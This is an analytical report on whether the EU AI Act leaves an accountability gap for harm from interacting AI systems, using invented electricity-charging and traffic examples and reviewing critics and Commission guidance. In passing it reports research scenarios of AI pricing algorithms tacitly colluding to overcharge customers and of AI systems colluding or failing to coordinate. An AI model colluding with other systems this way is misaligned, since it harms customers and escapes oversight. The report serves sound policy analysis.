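# Does the EU AI Act leave an accountability gap when many AI systems interact?

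## What the AI Act regulates and how AI systems come to interact

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, sets transparency rules for some others and adds no new obligations for the rest. Separate rules apply to the large AI models that many systems run on. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

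These duties apply to one AI system or model at a time. But AI systems share roads, power grids and markets, and one system's output can become another's input. Critics of the Act argue that no one is accountable for harm that arises from interactions between systems, and that extra time to comply cannot fix this because the problem is in the law's design. Defenders reply that the Act's provisions already cover connected systems. Others argue that laws on matters such as cybersecurity and product liability fill any gap the Act leaves.

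### A law modelled on product safety

In February 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a White Paper on AI. It proposed that providers of high-risk AI show that a system meets legal requirements before selling it, much as manufacturers do under the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product rules. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, criticises the White Paper for grouping AI with toys, radio equipment and fertilisers, and for neglecting the possibility that an AI system is part of something larger, such as infrastructure. The Commission kept the White Paper's approach in its proposal of April 2021, and it remained in place after three years of negotiation. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explicitly ties the high-risk rules to the New Legislative Framework.

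Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, also find that product safety is at the law's core. They point out that the law treats AI systems as products, when it could have treated them as bureaucratic processes. If an agency uses a tool to score applicants for welfare benefits, for example, the Act starts from the tool, whereas a law about processes would start from how the agency's staff and software together reach decisions.

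A check before sale suits only products with clear boundaries, so that the assessor knows what to test and a later inspector can tell whether the product in use is still the one that passed. There must also be a maker who carries out the check, vouches for the result and takes the product back if it proves dangerous. The Act's terms reflect these requirements. They include "placing on the market", the first supply of a system in the EU; "substantial modification", an unplanned later change that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose; and "recall". These terms fit a toy easily, but not an electricity network running software from twenty companies, because no one places the network on the market and no one can recall it.

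The underlying premise is that the law can regulate AI one system at a time, each with clear boundaries and an identifiable responsible party. Critics describe this premise in different words, and this report uses "bounded-system assumption" as shorthand for what their descriptions share.

### Systems, roles and purposes

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Because the definition depends on inference, Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A network may therefore contain both AI systems and ordinary automation, and the Act covers only the AI systems. The recital also covers both standalone AI and AI that is a component of a product.

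The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. One organisation can be both, as when a company builds a tool for its own use. Providers bear most of the duties for high-risk systems, and deployers have a lighter set.

A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. The system's risk class depends largely on this stated purpose. The Act also has a few provisions on interaction with other AI systems, and the Act's defenders rely on them.

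### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route to high-risk status is through product law. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I require an outside body to assess that product. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of software that times the closing of lift doors. Its provider may have built it for efficiency, but it is a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. A music recommender in a connected toy is not a safety component. Most of the Act does not apply directly to some Annex I products, including cars, aircraft and now machinery. Sector laws are to adopt matching requirements for these products instead.

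The second route to the high-risk class depends on how a system is used. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* covers eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control. A provider can exempt a system in these areas by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption.

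Point 2 of Annex III matters most for networked harm. It covers an AI system only if its intended role is that of a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. After the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for performance optimisation or convenience do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

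The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of examples linked to its draft guidelines, shows which systems officials would classify as high-risk. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights would qualify, but one that only analyses traffic flow would not. On the electricity grid, a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns would qualify, but one that forecasts grid imbalances, for example every fifteen minutes, would not. The Commission concedes that a faulty forecast could mislead market players, affect grid stability and so disrupt supply, but finds no "direct link between the system and potential harm".

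In that last example, the forecaster would cause damage indirectly, through the reactions of others, some of them presumably automated, and for this reason the Commission does not class it as high-risk. A lawyer could contest that reading, since the amended Act treats any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component, and power cuts can do that. The guidelines are still a draft, but if the final version keeps this position, a system can help to destabilise a grid without being subject to any of the high-risk duties.

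### Conformity assessment

The Act sets requirements for how providers of high-risk systems manage risk, select data, keep logs, write documentation, allow for human oversight and make their systems accurate and secure. Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a system meets these requirements.

Who carries out the conformity assessment depends on the type of system. For products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which may involve a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. For critical infrastructure and every other Annex III area except biometrics, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", in which the provider does the assessment itself. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to verify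 its quality management system, examine its technical documentation against the requirements, and check that the system's design and development match that documentation.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned in advance for a system that keeps learning do not. The assessment covers only one system and its documentation. The deployer or the network operator, who is best placed to know about the neighbouring systems, has no formal part in it.

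### General-purpose models and "systemic risk"

A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and developers can build it into many systems. Because such models have no single intended purpose, they fit poorly into a law designed around products. Legislators added rules for them late, after ChatGPT became popular. Kaminski and Selbst describe these rules as a departure from the Act's product-safety core.

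Providers of models "with systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must notify the Commission when they develop such a model and take steps to ensure its safety and security.

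The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) explains that in finance, "systemic" refers instead to failures that cascade through the dependencies between institutions. If two systems built on modest models interacted badly, the resulting damage would not meet the Act's definition, however large it was.

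### Who supervises what

The Act also divides supervision between AI systems and general-purpose models. Market surveillance authorities in each member state enforce the rules on AI systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and the Digital Omnibus has settled which AI systems the Office also supervises.

| Object of supervision | Supervisor |
|---|---|
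| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group | AI Office, except for regulated products, critical infrastructure and certain uses in policing, border control, finance and justice |
| AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| AI systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |
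| Other AI systems | National market surveillance authorities |

National authorities supervise most deployers, even where the AI Office supervises the provider. The exception is a deployer that is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group. National authorities also supervise AI systems used in critical infrastructure. Suppose a grid operator uses a control system built on a large model. The AI Office supervises the model, and a national authority supervises the control system. If a problem on the grid also involves a system in a neighbouring country, that country's authority becomes involved too. The law requires the authorities to cooperate with the AI Office, but each inquiry is still into a particular system or model and the company behind it.

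### Three ways for AI systems to interact

A multi-system deployment is any setting in which the outputs or actions of several AI systems affect one another or have a combined effect on the same people or infrastructure. Kinds of multi-system deployment differ in who controls the combination.

In the simplest case, one provider sells a composite system made of several AI components that serve one purpose. In a traffic-control package, for example, one component counts cars, another predicts congestion and a third sets the lights. The product model works well here because the package has a clear boundary and an identifiable provider.

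A deployer can also assemble a chain from several suppliers. For example, a water utility might feed one company's demand forecasts into another company's pump controller. Each supplier is the provider of its own system. If the utility has developed a new system for its own use, it is the chain's provider as well as its deployer. If it has only connected two finished systems, it is much less clear whether the chain has a provider.

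Independent interacting systems are under separate control, have separate purposes and affect one another without a common provider. For example, charging software from rival companies might respond to the same low electricity price, so that thousands of cars start drawing power from one local grid in the same minute. No one designed that combination, and the companies may have no contract with one another. Because each program is meant to save its customers money, it may well fall outside the high-risk class.

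Such settings produce two kinds of harm. Cumulative harm builds up from many effects that are each small or acceptable alone, as in the charging example. It also occurs when hiring tools from different companies share a flaw, so that an applicant wrongly rejected by one is rejected by every employer in town. Cascading harm spreads when one system's failure or output triggers failures in others. For example, a forecasting system underestimates demand for water, the pump controller lowers the pressure, and a leak detector misreads the drop as a burst pipe and closes the valves. An investigator can look for the start of a cascade, but may find no malfunction behind cumulative harm, because every system worked as documented.

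### What accountability requires

"No one is accountable" can mean several things, and the dispute is easier to follow once accountability is split into three duties.

The duty to prevent applies before any harm occurs. Someone must look for the danger and reduce it, and the Act provides for this through risk management and conformity assessment. The duty to explain applies after harm occurs, when someone must find out what happened and tell the authorities or the people affected. Logs and serious incident reports help with this. Under the Act, an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, counts as a serious incident if it causes, even indirectly, death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

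The duty to repair includes stopping the harm and compensating for the loss. The Act covers the first through corrective measures and recalls. It leaves compensation to other law, and existing rights to damages, including those under product liability law, remain intact (recital 9). People can lodge complaints with the authorities, but Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act gives individuals no right of redress.

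An accountability gap exists when a harm occurs and no one had a duty to prevent, explain or repair it. Each duty needs to be examined separately, because one can exist without the others. A court might order a grid operator to compensate households for a blackout, even though no one had a duty to test the combination of systems that caused it and no company held enough of the records to reconstruct it.

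## The argument that the gap is structural

Critics who call the accountability gap structural mean that it would remain even if every provider and deployer obeyed the AI Act in full and every authority enforced it. Their versions differ in wording and emphasis, but the steps are roughly these:

1. The Act's duties attach to one AI system or one general-purpose model at a time.
2. Companies and authorities judge compliance for that one system or model.
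3. Some harms arise from interactions between systems, and an examination of any one system would not reveal them.
4. No one has a duty that covers interactions between systems under separate control.
5. Harm can therefore occur although everyone involved has complied.

### Three schedulers and one substation

In an invented case, much simpler than any real grid, a local substation can carry 10 megawatts (MW) and is carrying 7.5 MW on a winter night. Three rival firms run AI schedulers that charge their customers' cars when electricity is cheap, and each firm controls 1.2 MW of charging in the area. If one firm's cars start to charge, the load rises to 8.7 MW. If two firms' cars do, it rises to 9.9 MW, which the substation can still carry. But all three schedulers respond to the same low price in the same minute. The load jumps to 11.1 MW and the substation trips, meaning that its protective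 equipment disconnects it from the network. Automatic switches move 3 MW of the disconnected load to a neighbouring substation, which has the same 10 MW limit and already carries 8 MW. Its load rises to 11 MW and it trips too. Customers who were drawing a total of 19.1 MW lose power.

The overload is a cumulative harm, and the second trip is a cascading one. Each scheduler did what its maker promised and bought electricity at the lowest price. All three products would have passed tests individually and in every pair.

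The Act may not have given anyone a duty to prevent this. A firm that examined its own scheduler would have found 1.2 MW of charging against 2.5 MW of spare capacity, and it could not have seen the danger without knowing the substation's load and its rivals' plans. The Act may not even require a firm to check its own scheduler, since software designed to cut bills may well fall outside the high-risk class. The test that could bring it in depends on the consequences of a component failing, and no component failed here. The car owners are not deployers, because they use the service privately. The grid operator has the best view of the total load, but it neither provides nor uses the schedulers, so the Act gives it no duty concerning them.

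The duty to explain is little more help. Each firm's log shows a correct response to a price, and the operator's meters show only a total. To explain the outage, someone would have to combine the four sets of records, and the Act doesn't make anyone responsible for doing that. The outage may not even qualify as a serious incident, because disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible, and this outage is temporary.

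Withdrawing any one of the three products would hold the load at 9.9 MW and stop the trips, but an authority would have no reason to pick one firm over another. Compensation depends on other law, where causation is hard to assign because it can depend on the number of firms. With three firms, each is a cause in the ordinary sense, since the substation would not have tripped without it. If a fourth firm of the same size is added, the load rises to 12.3 MW. Removing any single firm would then leave 11.1 MW, which is still enough to trip the substation, so each of the four could truthfully say that its absence would not have prevented the trip.

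Engineers know this pattern well. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of cars that charge according to price, and almost all of them found that the shared price creates a new peak in local grids. But 34 of the 38 simulations among them fixed the price in advance. In a real market, cars that rush to a cheap hour raise its price, which shifts some charging to other hours. When half of the 100 German households in Hirth's simulation had cars that followed the price, the local peak rose by 260% under fixed prices and by 5% when prices could respond. Both figures are adjusted for the extra electricity the cars used. Peaks can still form where a neighbourhood has far more electric cars than the national average, or where the cars charge at high power.

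So the invented case would arise only in an unusual neighbourhood, and it could arise there without AI. Three sets of ordinary timers, which the Act does not cover, would also overload the substation. Some of what critics blame on the Act seems to be a general problem of shared infrastructure.

### Where the Act draws its line

Few people dispute that the Act's duties attach to single systems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) identifies three activities that the Act regulates, all of which involve supplying an AI system or starting to use it. Each presupposes a particular system and a particular actor, but when three schedulers happen to interact, no one has supplied the interaction. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, says the Act's design has a practical reason, which is that making one actor primarily responsible before a product reaches the market spares several companies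 from doing the same compliance work. To refute the claim about single systems, a defender of the Act would have to find a duty that applies to a group of separately controlled systems. A duty that applies to a composite system would not count, because the law can treat that as one system with one provider.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) comes closest to stating the bounded-system assumption outright. It says the Act "(tacitly) assumes" that systems and models "can be meaningfully bounded at deployment". It says the Act also assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable over time and that clear roles can divide responsibility among people. The paper argues that this approach may work for conventional AI but becomes brittle for AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps, use outside tools and have little supervision. An agent's risks depend on its tools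 and permissions, which can change after the assessment. The companies that supply the tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, which then relies mainly on contracts to make them share information.

Their argument concerns agents, and the difficulty with agents is that nobody can say where a system ends. The charging schedulers could be ordinary software with fixed boundaries and stable behaviour, and the harm would still fall outside all of them. Critics often treat these two problems as one.

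The first difficulty is common in practice. The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that works on applying the Act, points to modular software, frequent updates and outside data services. It notes that companies mix vendors' models with their own tools until it is hard to tell a provider from a deployer. Osmond and Jego (2026) go further in *Mind the Gap*, arguing that the two roles collapse here. Their example is a company that takes a freely available language model, adds code that lets it act repeatedly and connects it to a live database. This overstates the problem, because the company may have become the provider of a system for its own use. Unclear roles make the responsible party hard to identify, but that party still exists. The structural argument needs cases with no responsible party, and independent systems that interact are much better examples of this than composite systems.

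The claim that companies and authorities judge compliance one system at a time would be wrong if an assessor had to fail a system because of the other systems around it, for instance if a charging firm had to test its scheduler alongside its rivals' products. Article 15(4) is the provision most likely to require this. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies, including those that stem from interaction with "other systems". Those words, on which the Act's defenders rely heavily, most naturally describe how well a system withstands its surroundings, which all three schedulers did perfectly.

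### The complexity critique

A more radical objection to judging systems separately comes from the study of complex systems. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. An engineer can take a complicated system apart, understand each piece and predict the whole. In a complex system, behaviour comes from interactions, small changes can have large effects, and participants adapt to the rules. Paz argues that risk-based regulation suits only complicated systems, because it assumes linear causes, stable boundaries and largely predictable responses to the rules.

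Paz gives the example of a regulator that classes AI for hiring or credit as high-risk and requires bias audits, documentation and human oversight. Companies respond by splitting the decision among a filter, a recommender, a human reviewer and a later check, each of which falls below the legal threshold. The documents are all in order, but applicants are no better off, because auditors examine the parts while the discrimination comes from how the parts combine. For instance, the human reviewer sees only the candidates that the filter let through.

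Paz's story does not quite match EU law. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks is the kind of loophole Paz has in mind, but it would not help the many hiring tools that profile people. One company also owns the whole arrangement, and an authority could pursue that company as the provider of a composite system. Paz presents the story as a pattern that regulators meet repeatedly, but cites no actual case. The point about adaptation still holds. If duties depend on how a company describes each component, the company has a reason to divide its system into components that sound harmless.

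### Harm outside any one system

The arithmetic in the substation example is enough to show that interactions can cause harm, so the claim is partly a matter of logic. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines behaviour as emergent if it arises from the interaction of components and nobody can deduce it from the components alone. The overload is a mild case by that standard, because anyone with all the numbers could have predicted it by adding them up.

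Darius and colleagues' own scenarios, set in a future electricity grid full of AI agents, involve stronger effects. In one, a favourable weather forecast leads several trading programs to buy electricity. The price rises slightly, and other programs that follow price movements buy as well. News services report the rise, which sets off more buying, until the price no longer reflects the cost of generation and is liable to crash. In another scenario, one company's pricing algorithm raises its price slightly, a rival's algorithm follows, and each learns that the higher price is more profitable. Customers are overcharged without any agreement between the companies. These programs react to each other, unlike the charging schedulers, which never affect one another's choices before the overload. The researchers built the scenarios from existing research and did not run them as experiments, so they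 show how such harm could arise but not how often it does.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents for assuming that each incident is a single occurrence with one system at fault. An incident may instead come from several systems responding to one another, as the paper says happened with fuel prices in Germany, or from a series of occurrences that each look harmless. Two of its three authors work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity concerned with how AI systems cooperate and conflict.

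Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, sort such dangers into four levels:

| Level | How the harm spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many services rely on one model, so one flaw appears in all of them | A biased language model distorts hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail together or in connected ways | Financial models herd and amplify market swings |
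| Model and platform | A large platform spreads a model's output or creates a feedback loop | Recommendation algorithms pursue engagement and produce echo chambers |
| Model and institution | AI becomes part of government, finance or law enforcement | Predictive policing builds past bias into the use of police resources |

It is easier to find someone accountable at some levels than at others. A flaw in one popular model can be traced to its provider, a platform has an operator, and an institution has officials. When several companies' models act together, there may be no such party, so the structural argument depends mostly on that level.

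Hacker and colleagues mainly criticize the Act's definition of "systemic risk", which ties such risk to the most advanced models. They consider three readings of the word "specific" in that definition and conclude that a risk qualifies only if it is significantly greater in those models than in less advanced ones. A serious risk that older and newer models pose to a similar degree would not count. Like Carey, they contrast this definition with the focus on interactions in finance. They also observe that the Act follows risk "vertically", from a model to the services built on it, while the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, follows it "horizontally" among users, which is also how rival schedulers on one substation affect each other.

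Even a better definition of systemic risk would leave out the charging case. The four criteria that Hacker and colleagues propose are the scale of the damage, collective harm beyond the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets failures spread. Harm limited to two local substations is too small to meet the first criterion, but an accountability gap can exist for small harms too.

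A record of investigations would refute the premise about interactions if every apparent case turned out to involve a defect that a competent tester could have found in one system alone. The arithmetic proves that interactions can cause harm without such a defect, but it does not show whether this happens often enough to matter.

### Whether anyone has the duty

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that no one has a duty covering interactions, partly because it has two meanings. It can mean that the AI Act contains no such duty, or that no law does. An accountability gap requires the broader claim, because the narrower one shows only that everyone complied with the AI Act.

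The blogger andreisavine puts the argument most plainly in *How fragile is the EU AI regulation?*: "The coupling between systems belongs to no one." In the post's example, a tax agency uses an AI tool to help draft a ruling. The ruling feeds a benefits calculation, which triggers a review by social services, which draws on health records from another country. Over eighteen months, one of the tools becomes less accurate, but by too little to raise an alarm, and four steps later somebody wrongly loses a benefit. Each agency can produce its own logs, but nobody can show the whole chain. This is a good illustration of a missing duty to explain, but a weaker one of a missing duty to prevent, because one tool was faulty and its provider and deployer had reason to watch it.

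*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes the narrower point that no instrument requires an agreed classification of the risks in compound AI systems where "emergent behaviour arises from individually compliant components". A duty to assess these risks can exist without a classification, but a company will struggle to assess a kind of risk that nobody has described.

The premise is too strong for the largest models. The voluntary Code of Practice, which helps providers of models with systemic risk meet their obligations, lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among its sources of risk, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) accept that the Code acknowledges risks that emerge only between agents, "where no single model output is harmful in isolation", but object that it offers no guidance on reducing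 them and leaves open whether model providers bear any responsibility for them. The Code would not apply to a charging firm with a modest model of its own.

A deeper reason to doubt that a duty on individual companies would work is that they lack the necessary information. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that where agents from different companies interact, an effective response depends on knowledge of the whole setting, which no single actor can obtain alone. Even if a law required each charging firm to prevent overloads, a firm would not know what its rivals' cars were about to do. It could comply only by guessing, or by restricting charging so much that its product was no longer useful.

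A single provision, in the Act or in another law, would refute the broader claim if it obliged an identifiable party to look for harmful interactions and act on them. Grid operators' duties under electricity law are an obvious place to check.

### The problem of many hands

The underlying puzzle is older than AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named it "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one morally responsible. The usual responses were to blame whoever was at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the organisation collectively. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He defended a personal standard, under which an official's responsibility depends on whether their conduct helped cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily.

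In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which revisits her work for machine learning, she counted it among four barriers to accountability in computerised societies. Another was developers' habit of blaming bugs to avoid responsibility. The charging firms would not need that excuse, which at least concedes that something went wrong with the software.

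Thompson's later work both supports and limits the structural argument. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) looks at disasters such as the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and grants that the damage can exceed the sum of what all the individuals did, even after investigators have assigned all the blame they can. But Thompson also thinks that people stop looking for responsible individuals too early. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from the spill", but particular people neglected the usual precautions when they drilled the well. Officials should also expect common kinds of fault, even if they could not foresee the exact mistake.

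On that standard, the charging firms look less innocent. None of them caused the blackout alone, but each released all its cars in the same minute instead of staggering them. Dozens of published studies cover this exact danger, so a competent firm should have thought of it. It is therefore fairly easy to argue that the firms were morally at fault, but in this example they had no corresponding legal duty.

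Thompson's remedy is to prepare for future failures by appointing specific people to monitor an organisation's structure and change it or recommend changes. If the structure fails again, it is clear who should answer for it. Someone inside a ministry or a company has the authority to make such an appointment, but no one short of the state has that authority over three rival firms. This is the main difference between the old problem and the new one, and it explains why critics of the Act look to regulators and legislators rather than to organisational design, as Thompson could.

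### What full enforcement would leave

The structural complaint would still apply if the Act were perfectly enforced, unlike complaints about staffing and pay. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a figure of 125 staff at the AI Office in late 2025, against a goal of 140. They put its pay for senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Better pay might attract people who can catch a negligent provider, but it wouldn't help with the three charging firms, because an inspector who visited all of them would find no breach.

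Unclear wording is also an ordinary problem rather than a structural one, since guidance can often fix it. By this standard, several of the critics hold a milder view than the full structural one. Fernández Ashman and colleagues mainly want the Commission to rewrite draft guidelines. Gardhouse and Oueslati say the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice, and they look to technical standards and the AI Office to close the gaps. In their longer article with Kolt, they describe the problem as more one of "regulatory fit" than of scope, and they doubt that refining existing laws will be enough without more capable regulators.

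Paz makes the strongest version of the argument, that finer risk categories, better metrics and more expert oversight cannot fix the approach because it rests on a misunderstanding of the kind of thing it regulates. The charging example does not support a claim that strong. A legislator could require the grid operator to cap or stagger automated charging at each substation, and with 2.5 MW to spare, a cap of 0.8 MW per firm would have prevented the outage. This would be a conventional duty on a named party, based on a linear calculation. But it would attach to the substation rather than to any AI system, and the more modest version of the argument depends on that point.

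## The argument that the Act already covers connected systems

Defenders of the Act believe that it already obliges someone to look for harmful interactions and act on them. They rely on how the Commission draws the boundary of a system and on several provisions that mention or apply to other systems.

### AI agents fit the definitions

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission argues that the Act's definitions of AI systems and models are "sufficient to cover AI agents". It reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and has an interface, and that a model with an interface is normally an AI system, so the rules on both models and systems apply. The Commission may also consider an agent's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to designate the underlying model as one with systemic risk. It calls these views preliminary and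 has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety of agents.

Two agents that meet on the internet are two AI systems with two providers. The Act's definitions cover each system, but they don't determine who is accountable for what passes between them.

### Where one system ends

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) go further by treating several AI systems as one if they form part of a more complex system and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The aim is to stop companies from avoiding the high-risk class by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. A module that could claim an exemption on its own, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, loses that exemption if the whole configuration influences key aspects of the decision. The rule also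 covers agentic systems that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", as long as those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

Suppose a bank uses one agent to collect a loan applicant's records, a second to estimate income and a third to recommend whether to lend. The bank could not exempt the first two from the high-risk rules by calling them clerical tools. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary, interprets the exemption as covering only genuinely separable components that do procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A tool that translates the bank's letters after the decision would probably qualify.

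The draft also resolves most of the problem in Paz's story about the divided hiring decision. The filter, the recommender and the later check would form one high-risk system, even with a human reviewer in the middle, because the Commission holds that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. Horion, a commentator quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, called the rule a "particularly helpful signal" now that agentic AI is spreading.

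General-purpose agents may also fall into the high-risk class because of how providers present them. If a provider describes a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

All this is still provisional. The Act required the Commission to publish the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared on 19 May. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. It intended to consult the AI Board, which brings together the member states, once more before adoption. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not mention the guidelines in its summary of the Board's 18 November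 meeting, and no final version appears to have come out by then. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The whole-system rule is also hard to apply to critical infrastructure. Its phrase "individual decision" suits lending or hiring better than a pump controller, which makes no decisions about individuals. The Commission describes the rule as relevant to every area in Annex III, so it presumably applies to infrastructure too. Yet the test in the infrastructure chapter is what protective function an AI system itself performs, and whether a backup could prevent the harm. Officials conclude that a tool that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several. If a control centre has four such tools, each provider could argue that its own is not high-risk because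 the other three exist. The draft does not settle whether the whole-system rule would then require the four to be assessed together.

Under the same chapter, the infrastructure class covers only systems used by organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical. These can include firms that manage or pool customers' demand for electricity, so a car-charging firm could be one, but its software would fall in the class only if it had a safety function. A component that supervises another safety system qualifies. A master controller that supervises several others would therefore be high-risk and have a provider, but a group of controllers of equal rank has no supervising controller.

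The biggest limit is that a combined purpose requires somebody who intended the combination, because the provider specifies the purpose. The bank intended its three agents to work together, but nobody intends the combination when rival firms' programs happen to affect the same market or road. Even where the draft treats connected components as one system, it leaves open who that system's provider is, because it covers only classification. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities in the supply chain.

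### Duties that refer to other systems

The defenders' remaining evidence is the Act's duties. The table compares how far these duties reach for a composite system from one provider, a chain of products that a deployer assembles, and independent systems that interact. Articles 55 and 79 also apply outside the high-risk class, but the other duties in the table apply only when a high-risk system is involved.

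| Provision | Who must act | What that party can see | Composite system | Deployer's chain | Independent systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9: risk management | Provider | Its own system and the expected setting | Yes | Yes, for foreseeable connections | Only risks the provider can foresee and reduce alone |
| Article 15(4): resilience, feedback loops | Provider | Its own inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, for faulty inputs | Protects the system from its neighbours, rarely the reverse |
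| Article 25: supply chain | Provider, suppliers, sometimes the deployer | What contracts and cooperation reveal | Yes | Often unclear | No |
| Article 26: use and monitoring | Deployer | Every system it runs | Yes | Yes | Its own side |
| Article 72(2): monitoring after sale | Provider | Its own data and what deployers supply | Yes | Its own link | Its own side |
| Articles 79 and 82: action against risky systems | Market surveillance authority | Files it obtains from companies | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a separate case for each system |
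| Annex IV: technical documentation | Provider | Connections it knows about | Yes | Known connections | Rarely |
| Article 55: systemic risk | Provider of a most advanced model | The model's behaviour in tests and use | Only if built on such a model | Only if built on such a model | Tendencies of one model |

Article 9 gives the Act's defenders more support than critics tend to admit. It requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of normal use, and to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse and any further risks that monitoring later reveals. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes use that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that these passages survived the July 2026 amendment.

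The reference to misuse covers only use outside a system's intended purpose, and most interactions happen in normal use. But the Act defines intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use. A defender can argue that a firm selling traffic controllers knows other controllers will operate at nearby junctions, so the risks of that setting are risks of normal use.

In an invented case that tests the argument, two neighbouring cities buy AI traffic controllers from different firms. Both systems adjust the lights, so both are high-risk if the government has identified the two road authorities as critical. The road joining the cities has room for 60 cars. At rush hour the first controller lets 30 cars a minute onto the empty road and the second lets 20 a minute off, so the road is full after six minutes. The queue then blocks a junction in the first city, where an ambulance is trying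 to cross. Both controllers have kept delays on their own streets as low as their makers promised.

Article 9 plausibly applies to the first firm. A full exit road is a foreseeable danger for any traffic controller, and a sensor that keeps the lights red while the road is full would remove that danger. The firm doesn't need to know anything about the other city's software. So the Act can require one company to prevent harm that two separately controlled systems cause together, which is an exception to the structural argument.

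Article 9(3) limits this exception because a provider's duty covers only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or through adequate technical information. Suppose each controller also adapts to the other's timing, and their adjustments reinforce one another until traffic surges back and forth. Each firm might need the other's design to find the cause, but neither has a right to see it. The provider could warn its customers that it has not tested its controller alongside other adaptive controllers, but the warning would not get anyone to run that test.

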